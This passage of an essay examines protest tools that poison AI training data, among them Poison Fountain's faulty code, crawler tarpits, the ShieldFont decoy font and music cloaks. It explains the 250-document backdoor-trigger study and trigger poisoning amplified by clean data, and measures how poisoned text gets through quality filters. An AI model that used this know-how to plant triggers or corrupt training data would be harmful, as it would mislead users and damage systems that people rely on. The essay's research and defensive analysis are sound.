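Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 of these answers in August 2026, and three of them checked a sample of 322 by hand. They found at least one defect in 66.5% of the code and 69.6% of the text. One program saves a value only when there is no value to save, and a fluent sports report describes a game played by the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that doesn't exist. The checkers found no defects in the remaining third, so a company that trains on Poison Fountain may also get some useful code.

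The project seems to depend on very few people. Its developer wrote more than half of the posts on its Reddit forum and released 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026. Zhang and colleagues counted 64 relevant posts naming Poison Fountain across 25 Reddit communities about AI, compared with 465 for Nightshade.

### A font with two readings

ShieldFont lets an author publish text that people and crawlers read differently. The Brazilian design studio Seneda & Abrucio made it with Playtype, a type foundry in Copenhagen. It attracted wide attention in July 2026, although Fstoppers' *A New Font Reads Normally to You but Feeds AI Scrapers Nonsense* dates its launch to October 2025.

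Most crawlers copy a page's source code without rendering the page as a browser would. ShieldFont puts decoy words in the source code and uses glyph substitution to display the author's real words on the screen. Glyph substitution is a standard feature of digital fonts that can replace a sequence of characters with another shape, and designers normally use it for joined letters such as "fi". In the online demonstration, readers see "good luck reading this, you useless robot", while the source code contains "good comfort reading this, you yellow barrier". The decoys keep the grammar intact so that the sentence is more likely to pass quality filters.

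In tests by the font's makers, 55.8% of the altered passages no longer made the same factual claim as the original, according to Creative Bloq's *Type designers have created a free font that "poisons" AI*. The other 44.2% still did, so the font is unreliable for keeping information from a crawler. The makers also report that altered text can survive publicly available filters, but they have not published a test on a model trained on that text.

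They admit that someone targeting a particular site could inspect the font and reverse the substitutions. A company could also screenshot the page and run text recognition on the image. Doing that for the whole web would cost far more than copying source code, but a company could test a few pages from each site and use screenshots only where the recognized text differs from the text in the source code.

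### How much reaches a training set

A poisoned page can affect a model only if a crawler stores it and it gets through the filters. Companies don't publish what their commercial crawlers store, so Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that many AI developers use. They checked eight addresses where Reddit users had said a tool was running. Between January and June 2026, the archive stored 704 copies of generated pages from three of them: 511 from a Nepenthes maze, 179 from a blogger's homemade tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain. Each tool's developer ran the site to demonstrate it. The one independent Poison Fountain site on the list didn't appear in the archive at all.

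Deduplication, the removal of repeated documents, works well against a tarpit that reuses its pages. The blogger's program did this, so its 179 copies contained only 55 different documents. Deduplication hardly affects the other two tools, whose 525 copies contained 509 different documents.

Next, the researchers rebuilt the quality filters behind three well-known text collections and measured how much of each kind of text got through.

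| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered pages from Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain did better than ordinary web pages in two of the three columns, partly because most ordinary pages are not in English. When the filters did reject its text, it was usually because of a rule that most words must contain a letter, which rejects genuine technical manuals even more often. None of the filters checks whether a statement is true. A filter that looks for improbable wording wouldn't help either, since Poison Fountain's text was more predictable to a small language model than normal web text.

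The result for code is more worrying for developers because the filter for StarCoder2, an open model that writes code, let through 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from the software site GitHub. But StarCoder2 learns from code repositories, not web pages, so somebody would first have to upload the faulty code to a repository, which a program called Slopinator does automatically.

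Filters can also reject text for trivial reasons. In a test with a rebuilt version of the blogger's tarpit, 91.9% of pages passed the FineWeb filter when each paragraph ended with a full stop, and 16.4% passed without the full stops. A tarpit's author can easily add them, but a developer can just as easily change the filter's rule.

Only one poisoned page is known to have reached a published training set. Zhang and colleagues searched 443 million FineWeb documents and found one page of Nepenthes output, which includes the phrase "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population". Common Crawl had stored 36 Nepenthes pages in the same period. The researchers measured a 3% survival rate for archived Nepenthes pages, so they should have found about one.

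Text that people post on other people's sites has even worse odds. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated false claims in the comments under web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of pages, text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013

So about one page in 750 would carry the claim into the training set. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish but kept about two thirds of the false claims. It should therefore be a good defence against tarpits, but a weaker one against plausible false sentences like ShieldFont's.

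### The 250-document result

Supporters of poisoning often cite an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether it takes more poisoned documents to poison larger models, which train on more text. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (numerical settings), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text.

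Each poisoned document began with an extract from an ordinary text, followed by a trigger (a fixed string of characters that doesn't occur in normal writing) and several hundred random word fragments. The researchers wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant noticeable damage.

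The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or parts of words), a tiny share of the training text.

| Model size | Standard training text | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
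| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, although an essay in Stuff (2026) states that 250 documents could compromise the outputs of models "of any size". The models produced gibberish only when given the trigger, so someone who never typed it would have no reason to notice anything wrong. This helps an attacker stay hidden, but a protester needs the model to fail in ordinary use.

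A trigger is also much easier to teach than a general mistake, because nothing else in the training text contradicts it. Suppose a training set contains a million correct examples of how to sort a list. If 250 documents show a wrong method, there is one wrong example for every 4,000 correct ones. If the same 250 documents instead contain a unique trigger followed by gibberish, gibberish follows the trigger every time it appears, and another million correct sorting examples would not change that. Nightshade needs more poisoned images when a concept has more clean pictures, because the clean pictures contradict the poisoned ones.

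Poison Fountain's output resembles the wrong sorting method more than the trigger. Its mistakes vary from one answer to the next, so they are less likely to reinforce one another, and Zhang and colleagues' description doesn't suggest that they share a trigger. The 250-document result therefore doesn't show how much of its output would damage a model. The amount needed could be far larger, and nobody has measured it.

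Even a trigger's effect may not last. In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. They didn't test whether triggers survive the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Graf and colleagues tested something similar, using text that favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. After chatbot training, their smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, but models with 709 million parameters or more kept less than 15%.

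The protest tool that has come closest to being tested on a trained model is Venom, a toolkit that recognises crawlers and serves them altered pages. The abstract of a USENIX conference talk about it, *Fighting Fire with Venom*, mentions a study in which models trained on poisoned content performed worse, but gives no figures. Without knowing how much of the training data was poisoned, we can't tell whether the result applies to a training set in which poison is rare. There appears to be no published experiment of this kind for Nepenthes, Iocaine, Poison Fountain or ShieldFont.

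### When clean data makes the poison stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where adding clean data makes poisoned data more effective. They told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the resulting model answered 72% of Michael's questions in German, and never did so for anyone else.

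Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple equation. Suppose the tendency to speak German is the sum of two effects, one from the task (continuing a list) and one from the name:

German = a × task + b × name

In the poisoned examples, the task and the name Michael always occur together, and the responses are in German. If a is the task's contribution to the German and b is the name's, these examples establish only that a + b = 1. A model trained only on these examples tends to associate German with the task, so the effect doesn't appear when Michael asks about something else. The clean examples contain the task without the name and come from a model that doesn't speak German, so a = 0. Training on both sets therefore gives b = 1, and the model associates German with Michael.

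The effect also occurred with visible content. A model trained on 600 examples of giving Michael obsolete names for American birds rarely sounded as if it came from the 19th century. After the researchers added 20,000 examples of giving other users modern bird names, 71.9% of the model's answers to Michael sounded that way.

This is a problem for developers who test a suspicious batch of data on its own, because the batch may look harmless until they combine it with the rest. It offers little help to protesters. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the name that acted as a trigger from the poisoned number lists, so a tool without a trigger leaves no hidden effect for clean data to bring out. The experiments also used small models and covered only fine-tuning, whereas web crawlers mainly collect data for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

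### Music that teaches nothing

HarmonyCloak protects music by adding a perturbation meant to be inaudible to people. Jian Liu and Syed Irfan Ali Meerza at the University of Tennessee developed it with Lichao Sun at Lehigh University, according to AI Musicpreneur. It makes a model's training error as small as possible, whereas Anti-DreamBooth, the tool against fake portraits, makes that error as large as possible.

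A music generator learns by predicting the next piece of a recording from the previous ones. In the simplified form given by *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025), HarmonyCloak minimises

−Σ log f(xₜ | earlier pieces + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ < ε

Here f is the probability that the model gives to the correct next piece xₜ, δ is the added noise and ε is its limit. If the noise raises this probability from 20% to 98%, the model's error falls from −log 0.2, or about 1.6, to 0.02. Training changes a model to reduce its error, so with almost no error left, the model learns almost nothing from the song.

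According to a blog post by Dohler, HarmonyCloak's developers tested it on three music generators, which produced much worse music after training on protected songs. Like Glaze, HarmonyCloak is a protective tool. It shouldn't harm what a model learns from other people's songs.

The musician Benn Jordan, who has also experimented with number-plate cameras, has a more aggressive tool called Poisonify, which adds noise that makes software mistake one instrument for another. If a company uses such software to label its training music, its generator could learn the wrong sound for "piano". Jordan says the method "threatens to degrade the entire model" (quoted in *Sabotaging AI music with sick beats*). No published measurement appears to support this, and CDM's *Benn Jordan’s AI poison pill and the weird world of adversarial noise* judged the tool "not ready for prime time yet". The correctly labelled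 piano music in the training set would also dilute the effect of a few poisoned albums.

Other researchers have extended the approach. MusicShield's developers say that their tool also prevents AI from editing a song and works on more models than HarmonyCloak. *My Music My Choice* presents a way to protect singers from voice cloning. It reports that protected vocals scored 0.944 on a standard intelligibility scale with a maximum of about 1, while the AI's copies of them scored 0.558.

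Nobody appears to have published a test of whether purification removes HarmonyCloak or Poisonify. They probably would not resist it well. MP3 compression discards sounds that people are unlikely to notice, and an inaudible perturbation has to be made of such sounds. Noise and a general-purpose enlarging program removed much of the protection from pictures, and many programs can clean up or resynthesise sound. Until somebody runs the test, the makers' results are evidence only about companies that train on the files as they are.

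### What developers say they do

No major AI company appears to have said publicly whether it removes tarpit pages, Poison Fountain's output or protected music from its training data. We know most about how projects such as FineWeb and StarCoder2 filter their data, because they publish their filters.

Companies can defend against mazes simply by limiting the number of pages they copy from each site. Silvers's results suggest that some have such limits but apply them badly. His site received more traffic when he divided it into subdomains, and he suspects that many crawlers treat each subdomain as a separate website.

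Vasilios Mavroudis, who worked on the 250-document study at the Alan Turing Institute, recommended in Fortune (2025) that companies check their data sources more carefully, filter more aggressively and test finished models for bad behaviour. Zhang and colleagues also suggest checking facts, testing whether code works and watching the forums where people announce poisoned sites. Watching forums should catch the developers' own demonstrations, but not a site owner who sends crawlers to Poison Fountain without announcing it.

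### Civil disobedience or harm to bystanders

The case for poisoning starts with consent. In *Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well*, Bailey describes feeling numb on learning that OpenAI had taken Bailey's writing without permission, and doubts that robots.txt can help, because it is only a social convention. ShieldFont's makers object to the idea that publishing something means agreeing to its use in training, though they say theirs is "not an anti-AI project".

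The essay in Stuff, by three academics at Monash University in Australia, goes further and argues that poisoning may be justified civil disobedience. They compare it to the Montgomery bus boycott and to workers' sabotage of machinery, and cite the philosopher John Rawls, who called civil disobedience "one of the stabilising devices of a constitutional system". They accept that poisoning may break computer misuse laws in the United States or Britain and probably breaks AI companies' terms of service.

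Poison Fountain, however, doesn't fit Rawls's definition well. He described a public act in which people appeal to the majority's sense of justice and accept the legal consequences. Poison Fountain's makers are anonymous and intend its output to go unnoticed. The consent argument doesn't apply either, because they want to damage AI systems whether or not the companies paid for their data. ShieldFont is easier to defend on both counts, since its makers give their names and authors use it on their own words.

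In *AI poisoning* (October 2026), the Polish writer Wilkowski doubts that such methods count as resistance, because many of them affect only one work or one system, and the company can then update its defences. Wilkowski thinks an effective attack would have to make AI useless for at least some important purposes. But a more effective attack would also do more harm to bystanders, as the Monash academics recognise. People tend to trust AI systems too much, so a damaged model could spread more of the misinformation that protesters object to. If Poison Fountain worked as intended, it would first harm programmers who received faulty code and the people who relied on their software, and the company might find out only later.

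A false web page can also mislead chatbot users within a day, even if filters later keep it out of every training set. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes the case of a journalist who published a page of invented claims about being a champion hot-dog eater. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating them. Despite the title, the chatbots had almost certainly found the page by searching the web, since that is far too fast for it to have entered a new model's training data.

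Screen readers, which blind people use to listen to web pages, work from the source code, so they read out ShieldFont's decoy words. The font's makers have added a feature that gives screen readers the real text, but it is still in beta.

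## Whether the tools have worked as informal red-teaming

Red-teaming is useful when it has a specified target, a recorded method, a measured result, a report to someone able to fix the fault, and a retest after the repair. The table shows how far each group of tools meets these five criteria. "None known" means there is no public record, though a maker may have written to a company privately.

| Tools | Target | Method | Result | Report | Retest |
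|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV Dazzle, original looks | Yes | Yes | Partly | None known | On newer detectors |
| Glasses and clothes from laboratories | Yes | Yes | Yes | Papers only | Against some defences |
| Clothes on sale | Seldom | Seldom | A few small checks | None known | None known |
| Fawkes and LowKey | Yes | Yes | Yes | Papers only | On newer networks |
| Glaze | Yes | Partly | Yes | Paper only | None known |
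| Nightshade | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the laboratory | Four companies told | None known |
| Crawler traps and Poison Fountain | No particular model | Mostly | None on a trained model | None known | None known |

University laboratories built nearly all the tools that pass the first three tests. They named the models they attacked, described their methods and counted their successes. Glaze only partly passes the second test, because the Chicago team kept its code private. Harvey's CV Dazzle only partly passes the third, because its test had no photographs of bare faces for comparison.

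Most of the tools fail the fourth test. Nightshade is the exception, since Shan and colleagues state that Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI knew of the work before the paper was published. They mention the program's early downloads in the same passage, so they wrote it after the release. The passage doesn't show whether the companies heard about the work before the release, or what any of them did about it.

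The laboratory tools are therefore best described as published vulnerability research. Developers can learn from them, but nobody has made sure they do. Developers can learn much less from the clothes on sale and the crawler traps, because few people have recorded how these affect particular models.

### What outsiders look for

A company's testers have good reason to look for failures that would embarrass the company or harm its customers. They have less reason to check whether a protester can avoid identification or an illustrator can spoil imitations of their work, because the company's product is meant to identify people or imitate pictures.

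Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, proposed the name "protective optimization technologies" for tools that serve such people. Those affected by a system use the tools from outside, without the provider's cooperation, to correct the harm it does, move it elsewhere or expose it. The paper lists 17 examples. Three are by artists, including a scarf that software classifies as a face. (The list also describes Sharif and colleagues' spectacle frames as a way to evade face detection, although they attacked recognition.)

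Kulynych and colleagues describe the design of such a tool as a problem with two levels:

minimise C(x → x′) and maximise B(θ*), where θ* = the θ that maximises U(x′; θ)

Here x is the data the provider would normally receive, x′ is the altered data, and C is the cost of altering it. The provider chooses the settings θ that maximize its own benefit, U. The tool user wants those settings to maximize the benefit to the affected people, B. A red team would tell the provider that its settings cause harm. The tool user instead changes the data so that the settings the provider chooses for its own benefit are also better for other people.

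The researchers tried this on a simulated bank, using 1,000 real loan records from Germany, 800 of them to train the bank's lending model. In the simulation, volunteers with enough money took out carefully chosen loans and repaid them, so that the retrained model would stop rejecting poorer applicants who would also repay. Ten of these loans prevented nine wrongful rejections, or seven when other people also took out loans. But the bank also approved more people who would not repay, which shifted some of the harm to the bank.

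This data poisoning reduces a model's errors for one group, so poisoning need not aim to break a model. If the bank already knows that it rejects these applicants and finds the policy profitable, reporting the rejections to it will not help them.

Kulynych and colleagues add that a provider exposes its wish to keep control when it acts against such a tool. That is sometimes true, but email providers also block spammers' tricks. The reaction shows only that the tool interfered with the provider's system, and we need other evidence to decide whether the provider was doing harm.

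Some attacks can supply that evidence. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of membership inference, which tests whether a model's training data included a particular record. A person could use it to find out whether a face recognition company had trained on their photograph, and perhaps to sue. Another attack tries to reconstruct a lender's hidden model, which may be the only way to learn whether the model uses race or gender. A company that blocks these attacks protects its data but also makes its conduct harder to investigate.

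Outsiders may be the only independent testers available. IPVM, which tests surveillance equipment, reports that for two years it offered to pay full price for products from Flock Safety, a US maker of number-plate cameras, and that Flock blocked every purchase.

### A defence programme that wanted attacks

The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, has funded work based on the idea that open attacks improve AI. Its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) was a response to concern that small visual changes could mislead a machine. DARPA (2019) gave the example of a self-driving car reading an altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. Most defences worked only against the attack they were designed for, and the programme aimed to find broader ones.

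Bruce Draper, the manager of DARPA's GARD programme, compared its approach to cryptography, where specialists publish their methods and invite others to break them. He said that technology improves when its makers are open to "letting people take a run at things" (DARPA, 2021). DARPA's *GARD* lists the programme's outputs, including a testbed for repeating attacks, a toolbox of attacks and defences, and a collection of photographs for studying printed patches that fool object detectors. The University of Chicago was among the contributors.

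The Nightshade paper credits part of its funding to GARD, a DARPA programme meant to make AI hard to deceive. Funding a tool that deceives AI would fit that aim if DARPA wanted to learn about weaknesses, but the credit doesn't show that anyone used Nightshade to strengthen a model.

The paper does contain information a defender needs. The Chicago team tested several ways to find or neutralise Nightshade's poison, using 300 poisoned images per concept. A filter that removed images with unusually large training error caught only 47% of the poison and discarded 10% of the clean images. That left 159 poisoned images, easily enough for the attack to succeed. A filter that compared each picture with its caption also caught 47%. Replacing the captions with machine-written ones reduced the attack's success by less than 6%, because the captioning program usually still named the poisoned concept. The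 team also suggested improving the caption filter by training it to respond to the same features as the image generator.

A developer who read this would know that several ordinary filters were not enough. LightShed later flagged nearly all of the Nightshade images in its test, so the team hadn't tried a strong enough detector. Publication made LightShed's result possible, which supports Draper's argument.

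The comparison with cryptography is limited because outsiders can't inspect Clearview's network or OpenAI's training data. Cryptographers can attack the same published cipher that banks use, and everyone who uses it can learn from the result. Outsiders can publish an attack on an open model, but they may never find out whether the private one has the same weakness.

### The repairs went to the tools

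A red team wants developers to fix the weaknesses it finds, but most makers of protective tools want their tools to keep working for as long as possible. Bill Swearingen keeps his strongest noRecognition patterns off the internet for this reason. That is sensible for someone selling a disguise, but it withholds the information a developer would need to fix the weaknesses those patterns exploit.

Makers also seldom see what happens to their targets. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that people who cloak their photographs usually can't tell whether it worked. The Chicago team could test Azure and so noticed that it had changed, but couldn't establish why. Artists who post pictures treated with Nightshade get no feedback.

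In the clearest examples of red-teaming in this field, researchers attacked the tools themselves. Hönig and colleagues measured how well they could defeat Glaze and warned its makers, who released Glaze 2.1 and tried the same attack on it. This case nearly passes all five tests, but Glaze's makers gave no success rate for the repaired version. Pleimling and colleagues removed protections with ordinary image models and also disclosed their findings to the makers of the affected tools.

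These academics had an easier job than the artists did, because they could download the programs, run them as often as they liked and write to people who wanted to fix them. Unsurprisingly, more is on public record about the weaknesses of Glaze than about those of any commercial model that trains on artists' work.

### Free quality control for surveillance

If a camera company learns from a protester's disguise how to recognise disguised people, the protester has done unpaid work for the company. This is a serious objection to treating the tools as red-teaming, because it applies most strongly when the red-teaming succeeds.

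Albert and colleagues provide the political basis for it. In their scenario, a government uses face recognition against a peaceful protest. The protesters wear masks, so the government installs software that can recognize covered faces. They change to patterned clothing, and the government adopts a toolkit that defends against it. When they try printed glasses, the government switches to identifying people by their irises or the way they walk. Each disguise leads to more intrusive surveillance, and the protesters end up worse off than when they started.

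Albert and colleagues also criticise DARPA's announcement of GARD, which said that machine learning must be safe and incapable of being deceived. They ask "safe from whom?" A face recognition system can't tell a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so a defence against the robber also works against the protester.

A company may benefit without trying to. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that many people will have both cloaked and ordinary photographs online, because they forgot to cloak some or a friend posted others. A network that trains on both under the same name may learn to ignore the cloaks. That could have happened at Microsoft without anyone there deciding to defeat Fawkes.

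Harvey writes that intelligence agencies around the world have studied makeup as camouflage and referred to CV Dazzle in their work. He links to a 2017 video in which a former director of the US intelligence community's research agency discusses how a few dots of marker pen on the forehead might fool face recognition. Harvey presents this as proof that the weakness is well established, and it also shows that intelligence agencies were interested in learning about it.

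There are two good replies to the objection. First, a large company can pay to have its own systems attacked. The spectacle frames and patterned shirts came from published research that any camera maker can read, so protesters who wear them reveal little that the company couldn't already know. Second, secrecy would hurt the tools' users. If the Chicago team had shared Fawkes only with trusted people, independent researchers would have found it harder to show that it no longer worked, and some users would have relied on it for longer.

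Whether the work is worth giving away depends mainly on who benefits from the fix. Fixing a street camera that streams to anyone on the internet protects the people in the picture, while fixing one that can't recognise a person in goggles helps whoever is watching them. A tester who opposes surveillance has good reason to report the first fault and keep quiet about the second.

Albert and colleagues propose that suppliers refuse to strengthen systems for clients who would use them against protesters. They also suggest that systems log how customers use them and what attacks they encounter. Refusing would help if suppliers kept to it, though Albert and colleagues admit that voluntary rules have done little to restrain the spyware industry. The logs could harm protesters, because a police camera's record of attacks would include their disguises, which could be used as training data.

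### Three interventions that drew a response

In early 2020 Simon Weckert, who later designed the Digital Camouflage shirt, published a video of himself pulling a handcart of 99 smartphones through Berlin. Google Maps estimates traffic partly from the movements of phones, so it showed a traffic jam on a nearly empty street. According to 9to5Google's *Google Maps ‘hack’ uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams*, each phone had its own SIM card and ran the app's navigation. The cart had to keep moving, often up and down the same street. When a vehicle using Google Maps drove past at normal speed, the jam disappeared from the map.

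Google replied cheerfully that it could already distinguish cars from motorcycles in several countries, "though we haven't quite cracked traveling by wagon", and that such creative uses helped it improve the maps. Weckert told the Argentine newspaper La Nación (*La divertida respuesta de Google al artista que "hackeó" Google Maps*) that Google had treated the work as a kind of challenge.

In its reply, Google acknowledged the weakness but didn't mention a repair. Others later reproduced the effect, in one case with only 20 phones, according to Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020). Google never contacted Weckert. He kept the date of the performance secret so that Google couldn't find the phones in its records and punish the people who had lent him their accounts. The secrecy was prudent, but it made the incident harder for Google to investigate and for anyone else to verify.

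Weckert also told Android Authority that an earlier project had stopped working. The project compared the national borders that Google Maps shows in different countries, and it broke after Google changed the interface that lets outside programs use its maps. Android Authority called the change "possibly unrelated", and companies often change such interfaces, so the timing alone doesn't show that Google was silencing a critic.

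The same caution applies to the musician Benn Jordan, who made Poisonify and has tested Flock's cameras. In May 2025, Flock Safety responded to flaws that researchers had already made public. In its *Gunshot Detection and License Plate Reader Security Alert* (2025), the company said devices already in use did not need fixing, but promised software updates and better factory settings for new ones. Jordan's best-known video on the subject came out months later, so it can't have prompted those promises.

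In November 2025 Jordan and the security researcher Jon Gaines released the video, claiming in its title to have hacked the cameras in under 30 seconds. On 5 November an independent researcher published a paper that gathered earlier findings about Flock's cameras, audio detectors and the Android software inside them. Flock Safety (2025) answered the next day with a statement about its commitment to security. In the same week, two members of the US Congress called for a federal investigation of the company (Belanger, 2025, *Flock haters cross political divides to remove error-prone cameras*). They accused it of handling Americans' data negligently. Nothing in the public record connects their demand to Jordan.

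Jordan then learned that some of Flock's Condor cameras, which can follow people, were streaming openly. He took this to a journalist, as 404 Media's *How Benn Jordan Discovered Flock's Cameras Were Left Streaming to the Internet* recounts. In 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves*, a reporter describes standing at a junction in Bakersfield, California, and watching its live feed on a phone without a password. At least 60 cameras were exposed this way. A second person had now checked the fault on site, which made the evidence much stronger than a claim in a video.

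Flock disputes the broader accusations. In a 2026 blog post, the company calls claims that it had been hacked "false and/or misleading" and says it hired the security firm Bishop Fox for its annual test. A test that Flock describes as annual is weak evidence that the criticism changed anything. *Has Flock Been Hacked?*, a page on the critics' website Have I Been Flocked, describes a public records request in Iowa. The response indicated that neither Flock nor its customers there had made the mandatory disclosures after researchers found flaws in February 2025. We know that Flock responded, but we can't tell from these accounts how much it repaired or who prompted the repairs.

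Jordan has come closer to conventional red-teaming than any of the other artists. But the faults were in devices and network settings. Better passwords would fix some of them but would not make a plate reader any harder to fool.

In the third case, the artists were already official testers. OpenAI had given several hundred artists early access to Sora, its video generator. On 26 November 2024, some of them put a page online that let anyone use Sora. In an open letter, they complained that artists were doing unpaid bug testing and promotion for a company worth $150 billion, and that they needed OpenAI's approval to share their videos. OpenAI suspended the early access within hours. It said that taking part was voluntary and that nobody had to provide feedback.

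Here the cause is clear, because OpenAI shut off the same access that the artists had just opened to the public. The protest exposed the terms of the test but revealed no new fault in the model. It also suggests that permission may not solve the problems of informal testing, since these artists had permission and some of them concluded that it had turned them into free labour. They didn't oppose AI as an artistic tool, so people can object to unpaid testing without opposing the technology.

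### Two projects that altered no data

Two other projects had larger documented effects than most of the disguises and cloaks, and neither was designed to fool a model. *ImageNet Roulette*, by the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen, was a website that labeled portraits of people. Its model had learned the labels from ImageNet, a huge collection of pictures that researchers use to train and test image software. Some of the labels were racist or misogynistic. In September 2019, as the site spread on social media, the ImageNet team announced that it would remove about 600,000 pictures of people.

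The team said that it had been working on the problem for the past year, so the website is unlikely to have started the work, and this is a less clear success for informal red-teaming than it looks. The website may have affected the timing of the announcement, and it certainly brought the problem to far more people than a technical paper would have.

For *MegaPixels*, Harvey and the programmer Jules LaPlace traced where the photographs in public face collections came from and which companies and universities had used them. One collection, Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, contained about ten million photographs of roughly 100,000 people, many of whom had never agreed to be in it. The Financial Times reported on the findings in April 2019, and by June Microsoft had taken the collection down. Duke and Stanford also withdrew collections that Harvey and LaPlace had examined.

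Microsoft said it withdrew its data because the employee who ran the site had left. But three institutions withdrew their data within a few weeks of the same investigation, so coincidence is hard to believe. The case for cause and effect is stronger here than for *ImageNet Roulette*, where the dataset's owners could point to work already under way.

The withdrawal did not undo the training, however, and copies of the data remained in circulation. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues list MS-Celeb-1M as the training data for MagFace, which came out almost two years after the withdrawal. The network that the privacy tool Fawkes 1.0 used to calculate its cloaks was also trained on this dataset.

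Both projects avoided the main weakness of the cloaks, which had to keep working on unknown software. Their evidence was a label on a screen or a list of the people in a collection, and once the public had seen it, releasing a new model couldn't undo it. They also gave the owners something specific to remove, and removing it is easier than making a neural network robust.

### Robust model or robust pipeline

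A failed attack, such as CV Dazzle, Fawkes or Glaze, is much weaker evidence about a system's security than a successful one, which proves that the system has a weakness.

Suppose a company has a new face recognition model f. Let x be a photograph, δ₀ a cloak that someone calculated years ago against an older model, ε the perturbation budget, and L the error of the new model. Then

L(f, x + δ₀) ≤ the largest L(f, x + δ) for any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

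The left side is the error the old cloak causes, and the right side is the worst error any cloak within the same budget could cause. The old cloak is one of those possible cloaks, so its error can't exceed the worst case and may be far lower. In a hypothetical example, the new model might misidentify 5% of people with old cloaks and 90% of people with cloaks calculated against it, so a company that tested only the old cloaks would believe it had solved the problem.

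Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that their fine-tuned CLIP model largely resisted the existing cloaks, but they stress that it is still vulnerable to new perturbations. They think someone could design a cloak that fools it and every other network they tested. A new cloak wouldn't help people whose old photographs a company already has, but the possibility of one means that the existing tools' failure is not evidence that face recognition has become hard to fool.

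The pictures in their tests were already cropped and aligned, which helped the cloaks because they didn't have to survive unknown processing. But the collections were tidy and only one person at a time used a cloak, which helped the company. The results are good evidence about fixed cloaks against particular networks, and weaker evidence about a working service with millions of users.

A mimic can also purify the protected artwork x + δ, removing the cloak before training a model on it. The model then trains on P(x + δ), where P is the cleaning program. In Pleimling and colleagues' tests, P was a general image model.

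The cleaning step makes the mimic's pipeline robust but doesn't change the model the mimic trains, so a cloak can still spoil the imitation if a protected picture skips that step. Filters for poisoned web text work in much the same way, keeping the text away from the model without changing how the model would respond to it.

Noisy upscaling defeated Glaze by cleaning the picture, which did not show that image generators had stopped being sensitive to small perturbations. That difference matters to anyone who wants to use the tools as evidence about AI models. It may not matter to a company whose finished product works, or to an artist, since the imitation looks just as good either way.

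The distinction also matters for safety in other systems. Cleaning 20 artworks can take minutes, but a self-driving car has to interpret a stop sign almost immediately, and its designers can't choose which signs it will meet. A defence that works well for a mimic's training pictures may be useless in a car. To show that a model itself resists attack, researchers have to test it with new attacks designed against that model and any cleaning steps it normally uses.

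### Testers with a contract and testers without one

By late 2026, some outsiders had far better access to AI companies than any artist in this history. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of the non-profit evaluator METR had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four organisations. These organisations publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

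An embedded assessor can see whether a model has changed and ask why, which the Chicago team couldn't do with Azure. But the company must agree to the scope and has some control over what the public learns. A protester or illustrator has no such access but can publish whatever they find. The two kinds of testing complement each other, especially where the company and the people affected disagree about what counts as a fault.

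An informal tester who wants to report a fault may not know how to describe it. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) notes that machine learning engineers rarely describe such problems in the terms that security teams use to record and repair flaws. But *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) cites one that was recorded in the US government's vulnerability database. An email filter attached its scores to messages, so an attacker could collect enough of them to build a copy of the model and learn how to get unwanted email past it. The entry named the product and described the attack, details that a security team would not get from a garment that is only said to "confuse AI".

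Legal risk is another difference. Wearing makeup in the street doesn't involve accessing anyone's computer, though Harvey's original advice warned that masks were illegal in some cities. But someone who opens up a camera, copies a model or sends thousands of trial images to a commercial service may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) described the law on some attacks against AI as uncertain, and urged researchers to help lawyers by showing which attacks matter most and by considering the attacks' beneficial uses.

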